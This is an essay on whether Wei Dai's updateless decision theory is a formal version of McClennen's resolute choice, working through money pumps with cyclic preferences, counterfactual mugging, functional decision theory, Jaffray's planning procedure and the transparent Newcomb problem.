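# Updateless decision theory as a formal version of resolute choice

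## Cyclic preferences, money pumps and four ways of choosing over time

In resolute choice, an agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even when it would choose differently had it never adopted the plan. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, an agent picks a complete rule for acting from the standpoint it had before observing anything, and then follows that rule. The question is whether updateless decision theory is a rigorous form of resolute choice, and whether it would let an agent, such as an AI system, avoid exploitation while its preferences remain incoherent, for instance cyclic.

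### Preferences and the axioms they can break

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz interprets preference in terms of choices between two options. An agent prefers X to Y if, when those are the only options, it judges X worthy of choice but not Y. If it judges both worthy, it is indifferent. This interpretation leaves open what the agent should pick from three or more options.

It ranks prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. Getting a cup of coffee for certain is a prospect, and so is getting one only if a coin lands heads.

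Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent's preferences fit a single numerical scale. There is a function u, which gives each final outcome o a number, such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o in X. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms guarantee that such a function exists. Coherent preferences are those that satisfy all four:

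- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent likes at least one at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y after the same third prospect has replaced an equal share of the probability in each.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y in its eyes, and some other lottery between them is worse.

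Ordinary preferences can violate these. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines someone choosing between coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar (A, B and C). They cannot taste the difference a single lump makes, and they prefer less sugar when they taste no difference, so they prefer A to B and B to C. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they have a sweet tooth, so they prefer C to A. These preferences are cyclic, which violates transitivity.

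Cycles can also arise without any confusion on the agent's part, when it compares options on several criteria and prefers whichever option most criteria favor. Rabinowicz gives an example with a hundred options and a hundred criteria in which each step around the cycle has the support of ninety-nine criteria.

Someone with incomplete preferences may have no preference between an apple and an orange without being indifferent between them. We can tell the difference by making one option slightly worse in one respect and leaving it otherwise the same, which Gustafsson calls a souring. If the apple gets a bruise, an indifferent person will take the orange. Someone with incomplete preferences may still have no preference between the bruised apple and the orange, even though they prefer the unbruised apple to the bruised one.

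A violation of independence looks like this. Someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. They also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since now they risk getting nothing either way. But the second pair is just the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option, so the preference should not have flipped. (Continuity fails for someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar.)

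### The standard money pump

A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to pay for what it could have kept for free. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes gave the first example in 1955, describing a dean who trades in job contracts. In Gustafsson's retelling, the candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. They prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the candidate has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

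Drawing the problem as a decision tree helps show exactly where such an agent goes wrong. The tree consists of nodes joined by branches. At a choice node the agent picks a branch, at a chance node a random event determines the branch, and every path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies a choice for every choice node that the agent might reach while following it.

In the standard money pump, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. An exploiter offers C for A at node 1, B for C at node 2, and A⁻ for B at node 3. A⁻ is a souring of A, meaning A less a small payment. Any refusal ends the trading. The agent also prefers A⁻ to B, assuming that anyone who prefers A to B would give up some small amount to have A instead. Since it prefers C to A, it presumably prefers C to A⁻ as well.

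The outcome depends on how the agent makes decisions over time. A myopic agent treats each offer as if it were the only choice it will face. It prefers C to A, B to C, and A⁻ to B, so it accepts all three offers and ends up with A⁻, having paid for something it already had.

A naive agent improves on that by considering whole plans, but it ignores whether it will later stick to the plan it picks. Here the available plans lead to A, C, B and A⁻, and each of these is beaten by another, meaning that the agent prefers the other to it. A rule that permitted only unbeaten options would therefore permit none of them. Gustafsson instead uses the weaker uncovered-choice rule, which rejects an option X only if some Y beats both X and everything that X beats. This rejects A⁻, because A beats both A⁻ and B, the only option that A⁻ beats. The rule permits A, B and C, so the naive agent may set out to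 get B. After it accepts two trades, A is no longer available, and the last offer is a choice between B and A⁻. The agent prefers A⁻, so it abandons its plan and pays.

Sophisticated choice means predicting one's own later choices and taking them into account when choosing now. The usual method is backward induction, which starts at the last node, where the agent would swap B for A⁻. At node 2, accepting B therefore leads to A⁻, while refusing it keeps C. The agent prefers C, so it would refuse. At node 1, accepting therefore leads to C and refusing keeps A. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts C, refuses the next trade and pays nothing, even though its preferences are still cyclic.

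Resolute choice is the last of the four. Rabinowicz describes the resolute agent as surveying the outcomes it could reach, picking one it judges worthy of choice, and then following the path to it. Suppose it picks B, as the naive agent did. Both accept C and then B. At node 3 the naive agent trades B away, but the resolute agent refuses the trade, which it would have accepted if it had never adopted a plan.

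A resolute agent needs an outcome worth planning for, and cyclic pairwise preferences do not by themselves supply one. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still judge some member of the whole set worthy of choice, and vicious if it can't. If the cycle is vicious, the agent has no justified plan to stick to. Edward McClennen, the philosopher who developed resolute choice, assumed that every set of options contains a choiceworthy one. The uncovered-choice rule would be one way to satisfy that assumption.

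### A pump that works on agents with foresight

For some years, many writers thought the success of backward induction had defeated the money-pump argument. In the old story, the exploiter gets paid only because the victim does not foresee the next offer, and losing money to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality.

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a money pump that does work on a sophisticated agent. In this version, the exploiter repeats a refused offer at the next stage, making up to three offers in all. At the last stage the agent always accepts, because each trade gives it something it prefers and no more offers will follow. Working backwards, it finds that it would also accept at the stage before. So refusing the first offer would only mean making two trades instead of three, which would leave it with B rather than A⁻. It prefers A⁻ to B, so it trades every time.

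This argument has a weak spot. It requires the agent to go on trusting its own future rationality even at nodes that it could reach only by having already chosen irrationally, and it is hard to see why it should. Gustafsson avoids the problem with what he calls the Upfront Money Pump, which he and Rabinowicz had published in 2020. The agent again starts with A and has the same preferences. This time accepting any offer ends the trading:

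1. At node 1 the exploiter offers A⁻ for A. If the agent refuses, it moves to node 2.
2. At node 2 the exploiter offers B for A. If the agent refuses, it moves to node 3.
3. At node 3 the exploiter offers C for A. If the agent refuses, it keeps A.

A sophisticated agent reasons by backward induction. At node 3 it would take C, which it prefers to A. At node 2 it is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At node 1 it is choosing between A⁻ and B, so it takes A⁻. It pays at the first opportunity even though it knows all the later offers and could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

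The argument no longer requires trusting that the agent would choose rationally after a mistake. If the agent could reach all three nodes without choosing irrationally, it would take C at node 3. That would make it irrational to refuse B at node 2, so the agent could not have reached node 3 rationally. If it could reach only nodes 1 and 2 without choosing irrationally, it would take B at node 2. That would make it irrational to refuse A⁻ at node 1, so it could not have reached node 2 rationally either. The agent must therefore accept A⁻ at node 1 to choose rationally. Gustafsson adds that if small payments never change the agent's preferences, an exploiter can lengthen the series until the agent pays more than $1,000,000 at the first node.

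The sophisticated agent loses money because it foresees its own later choices. Oddly, the less thoughtful agents avoid the loss. A myopic agent at node 1 compares A⁻ with A and refuses A⁻. It refuses B for a similar reason, then swaps A for C without having paid. The naive agent also never aims for A⁻ if it uses the uncovered-choice rule.

A resolute agent can plan to refuse all three offers and so keep A. Refusing is easy at nodes 1 and 2, because the agent expects to keep A and prefers it to both A⁻ and B. The hard refusal is at node 3, where the agent turns down C despite preferring it to A. Gustafsson thinks this refusal is irrational, but he does not dispute that it would stop the pump.

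| Way of choosing | Standard pump | Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Accepts everything, ends with A⁻ | Refuses twice, ends with C |
| Naive, with the uncovered-choice rule | May set out for B and end with A⁻ | Refuses A⁻, ends with B or C |
| Sophisticated | Takes C and stops | Pays for A⁻ at once |
| Resolute | Carries out its plan, for instance to end with B | Carries out the plan of refusing everything, keeps A |

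The table also shows that we can't conclude much about an agent just because it avoids exploitation in one of the trees. The case against cyclic preferences needs only one possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent has to pay. Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational should not depend on which situations they happen to face, so it does not matter how rarely anyone meets an exploiter.

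### Separability and dynamic consistency

Two principles explain why the sophisticated and the resolute agent part ways.

Separability is the condition that a choice at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. The economist Mark Machina calls this consequentialism. To test for it, we can cut off the rest of the tree and present what is left as a new problem. At node 3 of the Upfront Money Pump, what is left is a choice between keeping A and swapping it for C. An agent that satisfies separability swaps, as it would if that were the whole problem. The resolute agent keeps A, and so violates separability.

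Dynamic consistency means choosing at each node what one earlier planned to choose there. The naive agent violates it in the standard pump, when it plans to end up with B but then trades it away. The sophisticated agent satisfies it, but only by ruling out any plan it predicts it would abandon. The resolute agent satisfies it by carrying out its plan.

These ideas first came up in work on changing tastes. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces them to the economist Robert Strotz in 1956, and then to an example that Peter Hammond gave in 1976. Someone is thinking of trying an addictive drug. They would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop, next best would be never to start, and worst would be to become an addict. Once they have started, however, they will prefer to go on. The naive person starts, meaning to stop, and becomes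 an addict. The sophisticated person never starts. The resolute person starts, and stops as planned. (Lotito, like much of this literature, calls both the myopic and the naive agent "myopic".)

In a money pump, the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, and their structure causes the conflict between plan and choice. McClennen was mainly interested in this kind of conflict, and one of his examples, which Lotito works through, uses a violation of independence. An agent prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. It also prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. At the start, it has two options. The first is a gamble that pays $2,401 with probability 34% and $1 otherwise. The second gives it nothing with probability 66% and, with probability 34%, a later choice between $2,400 and the 33-in-34 chance of $2,500.

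At the start, the agent most prefers to go the second way and then take the chance on $2,500, which amounts to a 33% chance of $2,500 overall. But if it reaches the later node, it will prefer the certain $2,400. The naive agent goes the second way and takes the $2,400 if it gets to that node. This gives it a 34% chance of $2,400 and otherwise nothing, which is a dollar worse in either event than the gamble it turned down at the start. The sophisticated agent predicts this change in preference and takes that gamble instead. The resolute agent goes the second way and, at the later node, takes the chance on $2,500 as planned.

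Suppose a machine could carry out any plan for the agent at the press of a button. The sophisticated agent would press the button for the $2,500 plan, but it will not attempt that plan when it has to make the later choice itself. The button makes no difference to the resolute agent. McClennen treats this as a separate condition, which requires an agent to evaluate a plan the same way whether it carries the plan out step by step or all at once. The sophisticated agent gives up this condition to keep separability, and the resolute agent does the reverse.

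### McClennen's proposal

McClennen developed resolute choice in papers of the 1980s and set it out fully in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). There he argued mainly against Hammond's derivation of the ordering and independence axioms from the principle that acts have value only through their consequences. Looking back on the book in *Rethinking rational cooperation*, he wrote that expected-utility reasoning needs revision to allow for rational people's capacity to coordinate with their own future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) quotes a passage in which McClennen speaks of "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves".

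The idea is to treat the agent at each node as a separate self that makes its own choice. If these selves do not cooperate, they follow backward induction, each doing the best it can given what it expects the later ones to do. In the Upfront Money Pump this leaves them with A⁻. By cooperating they could have had A, which all of them prefer to A⁻, including the self at node 3 that would have to pass up C. So the arrangement is not simply a matter of the first self giving orders. Jaffray makes the same point in general terms, noting that obedience to the first self is only one form of cooperation and that compromises between earlier and later wishes are possible too. He also asks why the later selves should cooperate. His answer is that they have some interests in common and cannot hide their intentions from one another, but this seems to me too weak a reason for the self at node 3 to pass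 up C when it is within reach.

Rabinowicz accepts that people have this ability in varying degrees and that it is good to have, but he denies that rationality requires it. A married couple with shared property can fall victim to a money pump even though neither spouse has cyclic preferences. Suppose the wife ranks y first, x second and z third, while her husband likes z better than y. She will pay to swap x for y, he will pay to swap y for z, and she will pay to swap z for x, so the couple ends up back at x and poorer. Nobody would call either spouse irrational for that, and Rabinowicz thinks the successive selves of one agent are in much the same position.

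The comparison is slightly unfair to the couple, because husband and wife disagree, while the selves in a money pump all have the same preferences. Gustafsson uses this point against a similar defence, which compares the exploited agent to players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does what is best for them and all end up worse off. Those players want different things, but he thinks selves that want the same things and know what the earlier ones did should have no trouble coordinating. If they fail, he blames the cycle in their preferences. McClennen also thinks they should be able to coordinate, but he blames the sophisticated way of choosing.

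## How updateless decision theory chooses a policy, and whether that is resolute choice

McClennen's resolute agent coordinates its successive selves by adopting a plan and keeping to it. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) coordinates them by working out, whenever it has to act, which complete policy was best from the outset and doing what that policy prescribes for its situation. Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, and revised it soon afterwards. According to the forum's reference entry, *updateless decision theory*, UDT addresses failures of dynamic consistency, such as those of people who keep snoozing their alarms. Resolute choice also addresses these failures.

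### The procedure

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the revised version, UDT1.1, in full. The agent starts with:

- a set of inputs it might receive, such as observations, and a set of outputs it might produce in response
- a set of policies, each of which is a function f that assigns an output to every input
- a set of possible histories E of the world, or of the parts of it that the agent cares about
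- a utility U(E) for each history
- a function M(f, E), the "mathematical intuition", which gives the probability that E would be the actual history if the agent implemented f.

It then takes three steps:

1. For every policy f, it computes the expected utility EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)·U(E), summing over all histories E.
2. It finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility.
3. When it receives an input X, it returns f*(X).

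The first two steps don't use X. McAllister notes that an agent which remembers f* never needs to calculate an expected utility again. When it makes an observation, it just looks up the matching entry. The agent can still respond to evidence, because a policy can prescribe an umbrella when the forecast is rain and none when it is sun. In most situations, an agent following the best policy responds to evidence much as an ordinary agent would.

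Dai's original version, UDT1, chose its response to each input separately. On receiving input X, the agent considered how the world would probably go if it returned each possible output Y on X, and it returned the output with the highest expected utility. It was already updateless in one respect, because it also counted histories in which X never came up.

Dai gave up this version because of an example. Suppose someone has just copied you and given the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Yours is 1. Each copy has to choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, they get nothing.

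A UDT1 agent with the number 1 considers what choosing A implies about copy 2's choice. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options earn nothing. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then both options earn $10. The agent is indifferent and might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing.

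A UDT1.1 agent compares complete policies instead:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

There is still a tie, between the last two rows. But the copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, and then each looks up its own number. If both settle on the third row, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. (A designer could also have rescued UDT1 by giving it an M on which only A succeeds for copy 1 and only B for copy 2. But then the designer would have solved the problem beforehand and hidden the answer in M.)

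Dai's copies all want the same thing, as do the successive selves in a money pump. But the copies don't know what the others did, whereas each successive self knows what the earlier ones did. Without that knowledge, shared aims and flawless reasoning don't ensure that the copies coordinate if each picks only its own action.

### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known test of updateless choice comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that can predict what you would do, tells you it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so it asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails.

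Only one input matters here, namely Omega's request after tails. That leaves two policies to compare:

- Pay: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

A UDT1.1 agent therefore pays. An agent that first updates on tails compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses.

Nesov rules out the obvious reasons to pay. You had not heard of the offer before the toss, so you could not have bound yourself to pay. Omega will never make the offer again. The coin is deterministic, so no copy of you in another branch of the universe is collecting $10,000. In the real world, paying only makes you $100 poorer.

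The policy that looks best depends on the prior. With these payoffs, paying is the better policy whenever the prior probability of heads is above 1 in 101. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, the paying policy is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the refusing policy $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. When Omega asks for money, the agent knows which of the two it has met, but a UDT agent still uses the p it started with.

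### Predictors and the ancestry of policy selection

Soares and Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a case with less exotic stakes in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). Their agent is an AI system that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly has written a virus that would cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million. Once the researcher deploys the virus, the only way to stop it is for the agent to pay $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and deploys it only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

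Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects, given what one has observed. Once the virus is out, an agent that follows this theory pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. An agent that chooses between policies sees that refusing is better, because a researcher who expects a refusal doesn't deploy the virus.

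Soares and Fallenstein call this way of choosing "policy selection", and it is the first of two ideas they find in UDT. They trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who in 2004 applied it to a problem with infinitely many decisions. They also credit Christopher Meacham, who in 2010 proposed a similar procedure. They don't name McClennen as a forerunner there, although his book came out before any of these works.

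The general argument for policy selection is that an agent that picks a policy can behave in any way open to an agent that updates first and then chooses, because "update, then do what looks best" is itself a policy. It can also behave in ways that the updating agent cannot. This argument is convincing if we judge agents by how well they do on average from the outset, but a defender of updating would dispute that standard.

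### What functional decision theory adds

The second idea in UDT concerns what depends on an agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) build a theory around this idea in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome.

They illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does but sits in a separate room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist reasons that her choice can't affect her twin's and that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 either way. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each. The FDT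 agent considers only the two cases in which both reach the same conclusion, and she cooperates.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it, even if neither system influences the other. For example, if a working calculator shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, a working calculator on the far side of the universe will show the same sum. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other's color.

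Formally, the agent picks the action a that maximizes

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x)·U(o),

where the sum runs over outcomes o, x is what the agent has observed, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would come about if it took a after observing x. Rival theories share this formula and disagree about how to read the arrow. For a causal decision theorist, the arrow covers whatever the physical act would cause. For an FDT agent, it covers everything that depends on the output of the decision function, including other people's predictions of it. The formula ranges over actions, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that ranges over policies, as UDT1.1 does.

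A variation on the virus case, which Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, separates the two ideas. The researcher has a stolen copy of the agent's original source code. After the theft, but before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus, the agent can modify itself. An agent that selects policies but judges them by their physical effects reasons that nothing it does now can change how the stolen copy behaves. It therefore sees no point in resolving to refuse, and ends up paying. An agent that regards its own choice and the copy's as outputs of one algorithm resolves to refuse. The researcher can work this out from the stolen code, and so does not deploy the virus.

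Nobody has yet said exactly how to calculate with this kind of dependence. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares ask us to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give, but do not explain how to compute probabilities on that supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. UDT1.1 has the same gap in M. Dai did not specify how the agent arrives at M's probabilities, so McAllister leaves this open.

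### Matching the parts

The parts of UDT1.1 correspond closely to those of resolute choice:

| Resolute choice | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|
| The plan | The policy f* |
| The time of planning | The prior standpoint, built into M |
| Carrying out the plan at a node | Returning f*(X) on input X |
| A choice may depend on more than what the agent can still reach | f*(X) depends on what f* earns in histories where X never occurs |

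The last row shows the violation of separability. If we remove everything from counterfactual mugging except the choice after tails, the agent is asked to give away $100 for nothing, which any agent would refuse.

We can apply the procedure to the Upfront Money Pump. The inputs are the three offers, A⁻ at node 1, B at node 2 and C at node 3, and the outputs are accepting and refusing. This gives eight policies. Four accept A⁻ and end there, two lead to B, one leads to C, and one refuses every offer and keeps A.

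A resolute agent chooses among only four plans, because a plan that accepts A⁻ at node 1 doesn't need to specify anything for nodes 2 and 3, whereas a policy does. This difference doesn't matter in the money pump, but it does in the virus case. The good policy there includes a refusal, which the agent never has to carry out because the researcher predicts it. If the agent could choose only among plans, the plan that keeps the virus from getting out would not include "refuse if the virus is out".

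A more serious mismatch arises at step 2. To compare policies, the agent needs a utility for each history, but no utilities can satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A). These theories are stated for agents with coherent preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares describe FDT as an expected utility theory. Soares and Fallenstein also assume a utility function, though only for simplicity, and they add that the problems they discuss arise however one encodes the preferences. To use UDT1.1 for an agent with cyclic preferences, we would have to replace step 2. The uncovered-choice rule, for example, would reject the four policies that lead to A⁻ and permit the other four.

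Resolute choice and UDT also depart from ordinary behavior for different reasons. Take an agent with coherent preferences in an ordinary decision tree, where what it gets depends only on the path it actually takes. Jaffray shows why such an agent has no need of resolve. Suppose chance brings about one of several events A₁, A₂ and so on, and the agent then chooses. The expected utility of a plan is

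Σ P(Aⱼ)·(expected utility of the plan's choices after Aⱼ, given Aⱼ),

where the sum runs over those events. The terms are independent of one another, so the agent can make the whole sum as large as possible by making each term as large as possible. That is exactly what it does if it updates on Aⱼ and then picks the best remaining option. Sophisticated, resolute and updateless agents all behave alike here.

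The split fails if the agent doesn't evaluate prospects by expected utility, as in McClennen's example with the $2,400 and the $2,500. It also fails if the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another, as in counterfactual mugging, where the $10,000 after heads depends on a choice after tails. In the money pumps and gambles that defenders of resolute choice discuss, the agent's preferences cause the conflict between plan and choice. In the problems that motivated UDT, the preferences are coherent, and the conflict arises because the world contains predictors and copies. UDT's success in the second kind of case is therefore not yet evidence that it would protect an agent with cyclic preferences.

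### Jaffray's way of computing a resolute plan

Jaffray had a different method for implementing resolute choice on a computer, designed for preferences that do violate expected utility theory. His main example is an agent that dislikes bets with unknown odds.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and also to a bet on yellow, even if the other bet comes with a small bonus. The agent first chooses between going up and going down. I will use $1 for the small sum that Jaffray leaves unspecified.

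- If it goes down, it gets $1 for certain, plus $100 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning the $100 is exactly one in three, whatever the mix of black and yellow.
- If it goes up, it sees the coin land and then chooses a bet. It can always bet $100 on red. After heads, it can instead take $2 plus a $100 bet on black, and after tails, $2 plus a $100 bet on yellow.

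A sophisticated agent predicts that it would bet on red after either result, because by then the odds of the other bet are unknown. Going up is therefore worth a one-in-three chance of $100. Going down offers the same chance plus $1, so the agent goes down. But if it had gone up and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, it would have had $1 more however the coin and the ball turned out. It has chosen a dominated plan, meaning that another available plan never pays less and sometimes pays more.

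The obvious remedy is to let the first self choose the whole plan and make the others obey. UDT1.1 does the same by choosing its whole policy from the standpoint of its prior. Jaffray objects that the remedy requires comparing every possible plan, which may take too long even in problems of moderate size, and that later selves may be unwilling to follow the plan. He looks for arrangements that require less of them.

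In the weakest arrangement, each self agrees only to take steps that belong to at least one undominated plan. The agent removes all other steps from the tree and then uses backward induction on what is left. This stops the agent from paying to return to an earlier position, which is what Jaffray means by a money pump, and from paying to avoid information. But different selves may follow parts of different undominated plans, and the combined plan can still be dominated.

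A stronger arrangement prevents this. The agent assigns a positive probability to every event, finds the plan with the highest expected gain by ordinary backward induction, and repeats this with other probabilities until it has a short list. No plan on the list can be dominated, since a plan that dominated it would have a higher expected gain. The agent then works back from the end of the tree. At each node, the self there chooses among the remaining parts of the listed plans by its own preferences, and later selves change their choices if necessary so that the parts together form one of those plans.

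Jaffray thinks it unrealistic that selves would agree to any switch, however bad. In the last version of his procedure, each self accepts a piece of a plan only if it judges that piece to be at most a fixed amount worse than the best one it knows the agent could carry out. The procedure may then end without a plan.

This gives later selves more influence than UDT1.1 does, and it shows that an agent can give up separability without comparing every plan. But Jaffray's notion of dominance assumes that the agent can tell which of two final gains is larger. His agent can, because its preferences about money are coherent even though its attitude to uncertainty isn't. The coffee drinker's preferences are cyclic, so they don't determine which gain is larger, and the method can't be applied.

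### Following a policy that nobody adopted

A resolute agent carries out a plan it actually adopted. In counterfactual mugging, the agent never adopted a plan about Omega, because it learned of the offer only after the coin toss. A UDT agent still pays, because it follows the policy it would have chosen from the prior standpoint, whether or not it ever had the chance to choose it.

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied sees reason to doubt that McClennen's theory covers as much ground as FDT. An agent can't have planned for a situation it did not anticipate, so sticking to real plans will sometimes not be enough. Schmied adds that he has not fully read the academic work he compares, so this is more a conjecture than a finding. He considers Meacham's theory, on which an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, the closest academic relative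 of FDT. Like UDT, Meacham's theory requires only a hypothetical commitment.

Schmied also suggests that an agent can actually make the commitment by resolving now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. This would make a resolute agent very close to an updateless one, since its one plan would cover cases it has never thought about. But a reader of Schmied's essay objected that such a resolution applies only from the moment the agent makes it. By then, the agent has already updated on what it knows. UDT has no such starting point, apart from whatever its prior includes.

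It also matters who gains from the policy. McClennen's selves cooperate, and in the Upfront Money Pump each is better off for it. The same is true in Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Derek Parfit. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if she believes you will pay her $1,000 there. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once you are in the city, you would rather keep the money, but you survived because the driver could tell you would pay.

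In counterfactual mugging, the self that sees tails loses $100 by paying and gets nothing in return, and the self that would have received the $10,000 never existed. Jaffray quotes McClennen as requiring that the arrangement between selves satisfy "intrapersonal optimality". If that means no self may end up worse off than it would have been without cooperation, a resolute agent may refuse to pay where a UDT agent pays. UDT would then be closer to the first self giving orders to later selves than to the cooperation McClennen had in mind.

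The self after tails could have a stake in paying if it might be a simulation, but this can't be the whole justification, because UDT1.1 prescribes paying even for an agent that is certain it is not a simulation. Omega may have to simulate you to predict you, and then you can't be sure that you are not the simulation, whose answer decides whether the real you receives $10,000. Soares and Fallenstein describe the updateless agent as acting, in a sense, as if it could not tell whether it was the real agent or the simulation.

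In a comment on Schmied's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran distinguishes the question of which act is rational from the question of which decision algorithm is rational. He thinks causal decision theory answers the first and FDT the second, and that the best algorithm will sometimes output an irrational act. On this view, UDT would identify which plan to want but would not establish McClennen's claim that carrying out the plan is rational.

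Abram Demski, in *coherent care*, rejects this division of labor. He thinks an agent is fundamentally many decisions that share a purpose, like the parts of an animal working together, so advice that sets some of those decisions against others fails the agent. This is very close to McClennen's picture of cooperating selves, and of all the arguments for UDT it gives the best reason to see UDT and resolute choice as one idea. It is most persuasive where the selves do share a purpose, but someone who refuses to pay would question whether the self after tails still shares one with the self before the toss. Demski also concedes that UDT has a real drawback, because someone has to supply the prior, while an agent that updates doesn't need one at the moment of choice. This is less of a problem for a resolute agent, whose prior is whatever it believed when it made its plan.

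### Updating, and what depends on a choice

The word "updateless" suggests another difference, because a resolute agent can update its beliefs and still follow its plan. Suppose it had heard Omega's terms before the toss and planned to pay. It can see the coin land tails, be certain of the result, and hand over the $100 without reconsidering its decision. So we should not use "updateless" and "resolute" as synonyms.

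Much of this difference is a matter of timing, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates. An ordinary causal graph has a node, D, for the agent's decision. The paper adds a node, D̃, for the rule that produces the decision, and lets predictions depend on that rule. An agent is updateful if it evaluates D given its observations, and updateless if it evaluates D̃ without taking them into account.

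They point out that choosing a rule is not enough by itself. An agent that first takes tails as given and then looks for the best rule will pick one that refuses. It has to leave the observation out of the evaluation as well. The resolute agent achieves this without trying, because it evaluated its plan before there was anything to observe. A UDT agent that deliberates after the toss has to disregard what it knows on purpose. (The Caprice rule, which is a proposal for agents with incomplete preferences, nearly erases the difference: the agent in effect picks a policy that no other policy beats and carries it out without reconsidering. But it too can update its beliefs along the way.)

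The graphs also show that updatelessness is independent of FDT's account of what depends on a choice. MacDermott and colleagues treat that account as a second, logical notion of causality alongside the physical one. Changing the agent's rule changes only what this agent does on the physical notion, but what every copy of the agent's source code does on the logical notion. Combining each notion with updateful and updateless evaluation gives four theories. The twin Prisoner's Dilemma and the transparent Newcomb problem are enough to tell them apart. In the transparent Newcomb problem, you see two boxes, one with $1,000 and the other with $1,000,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million there only because she expected you to leave the $1,000 behind when you saw the million.

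| Theory | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Causal decision theory, made updateless | Leaves the $1,000 | Defects |
| FDT, made updateful | Takes both boxes | Cooperates |
| FDT | Leaves the $1,000 | Cooperates |

Updatelessness accounts for the whole difference in the first problem. Agents that take both boxes can expect about $11,000, because the predictor usually leaves the second box empty for them. Agents that would leave the $1,000 can expect $990,010. An agent that knew of the problem in advance and could make and keep a plan would get the larger sum without any new notion of causality. The twin Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, has one decision and nothing to observe, so a resolute agent has no later temptation to resist. Whether it cooperates depends entirely on whether it thinks its choice settles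 its twin's.

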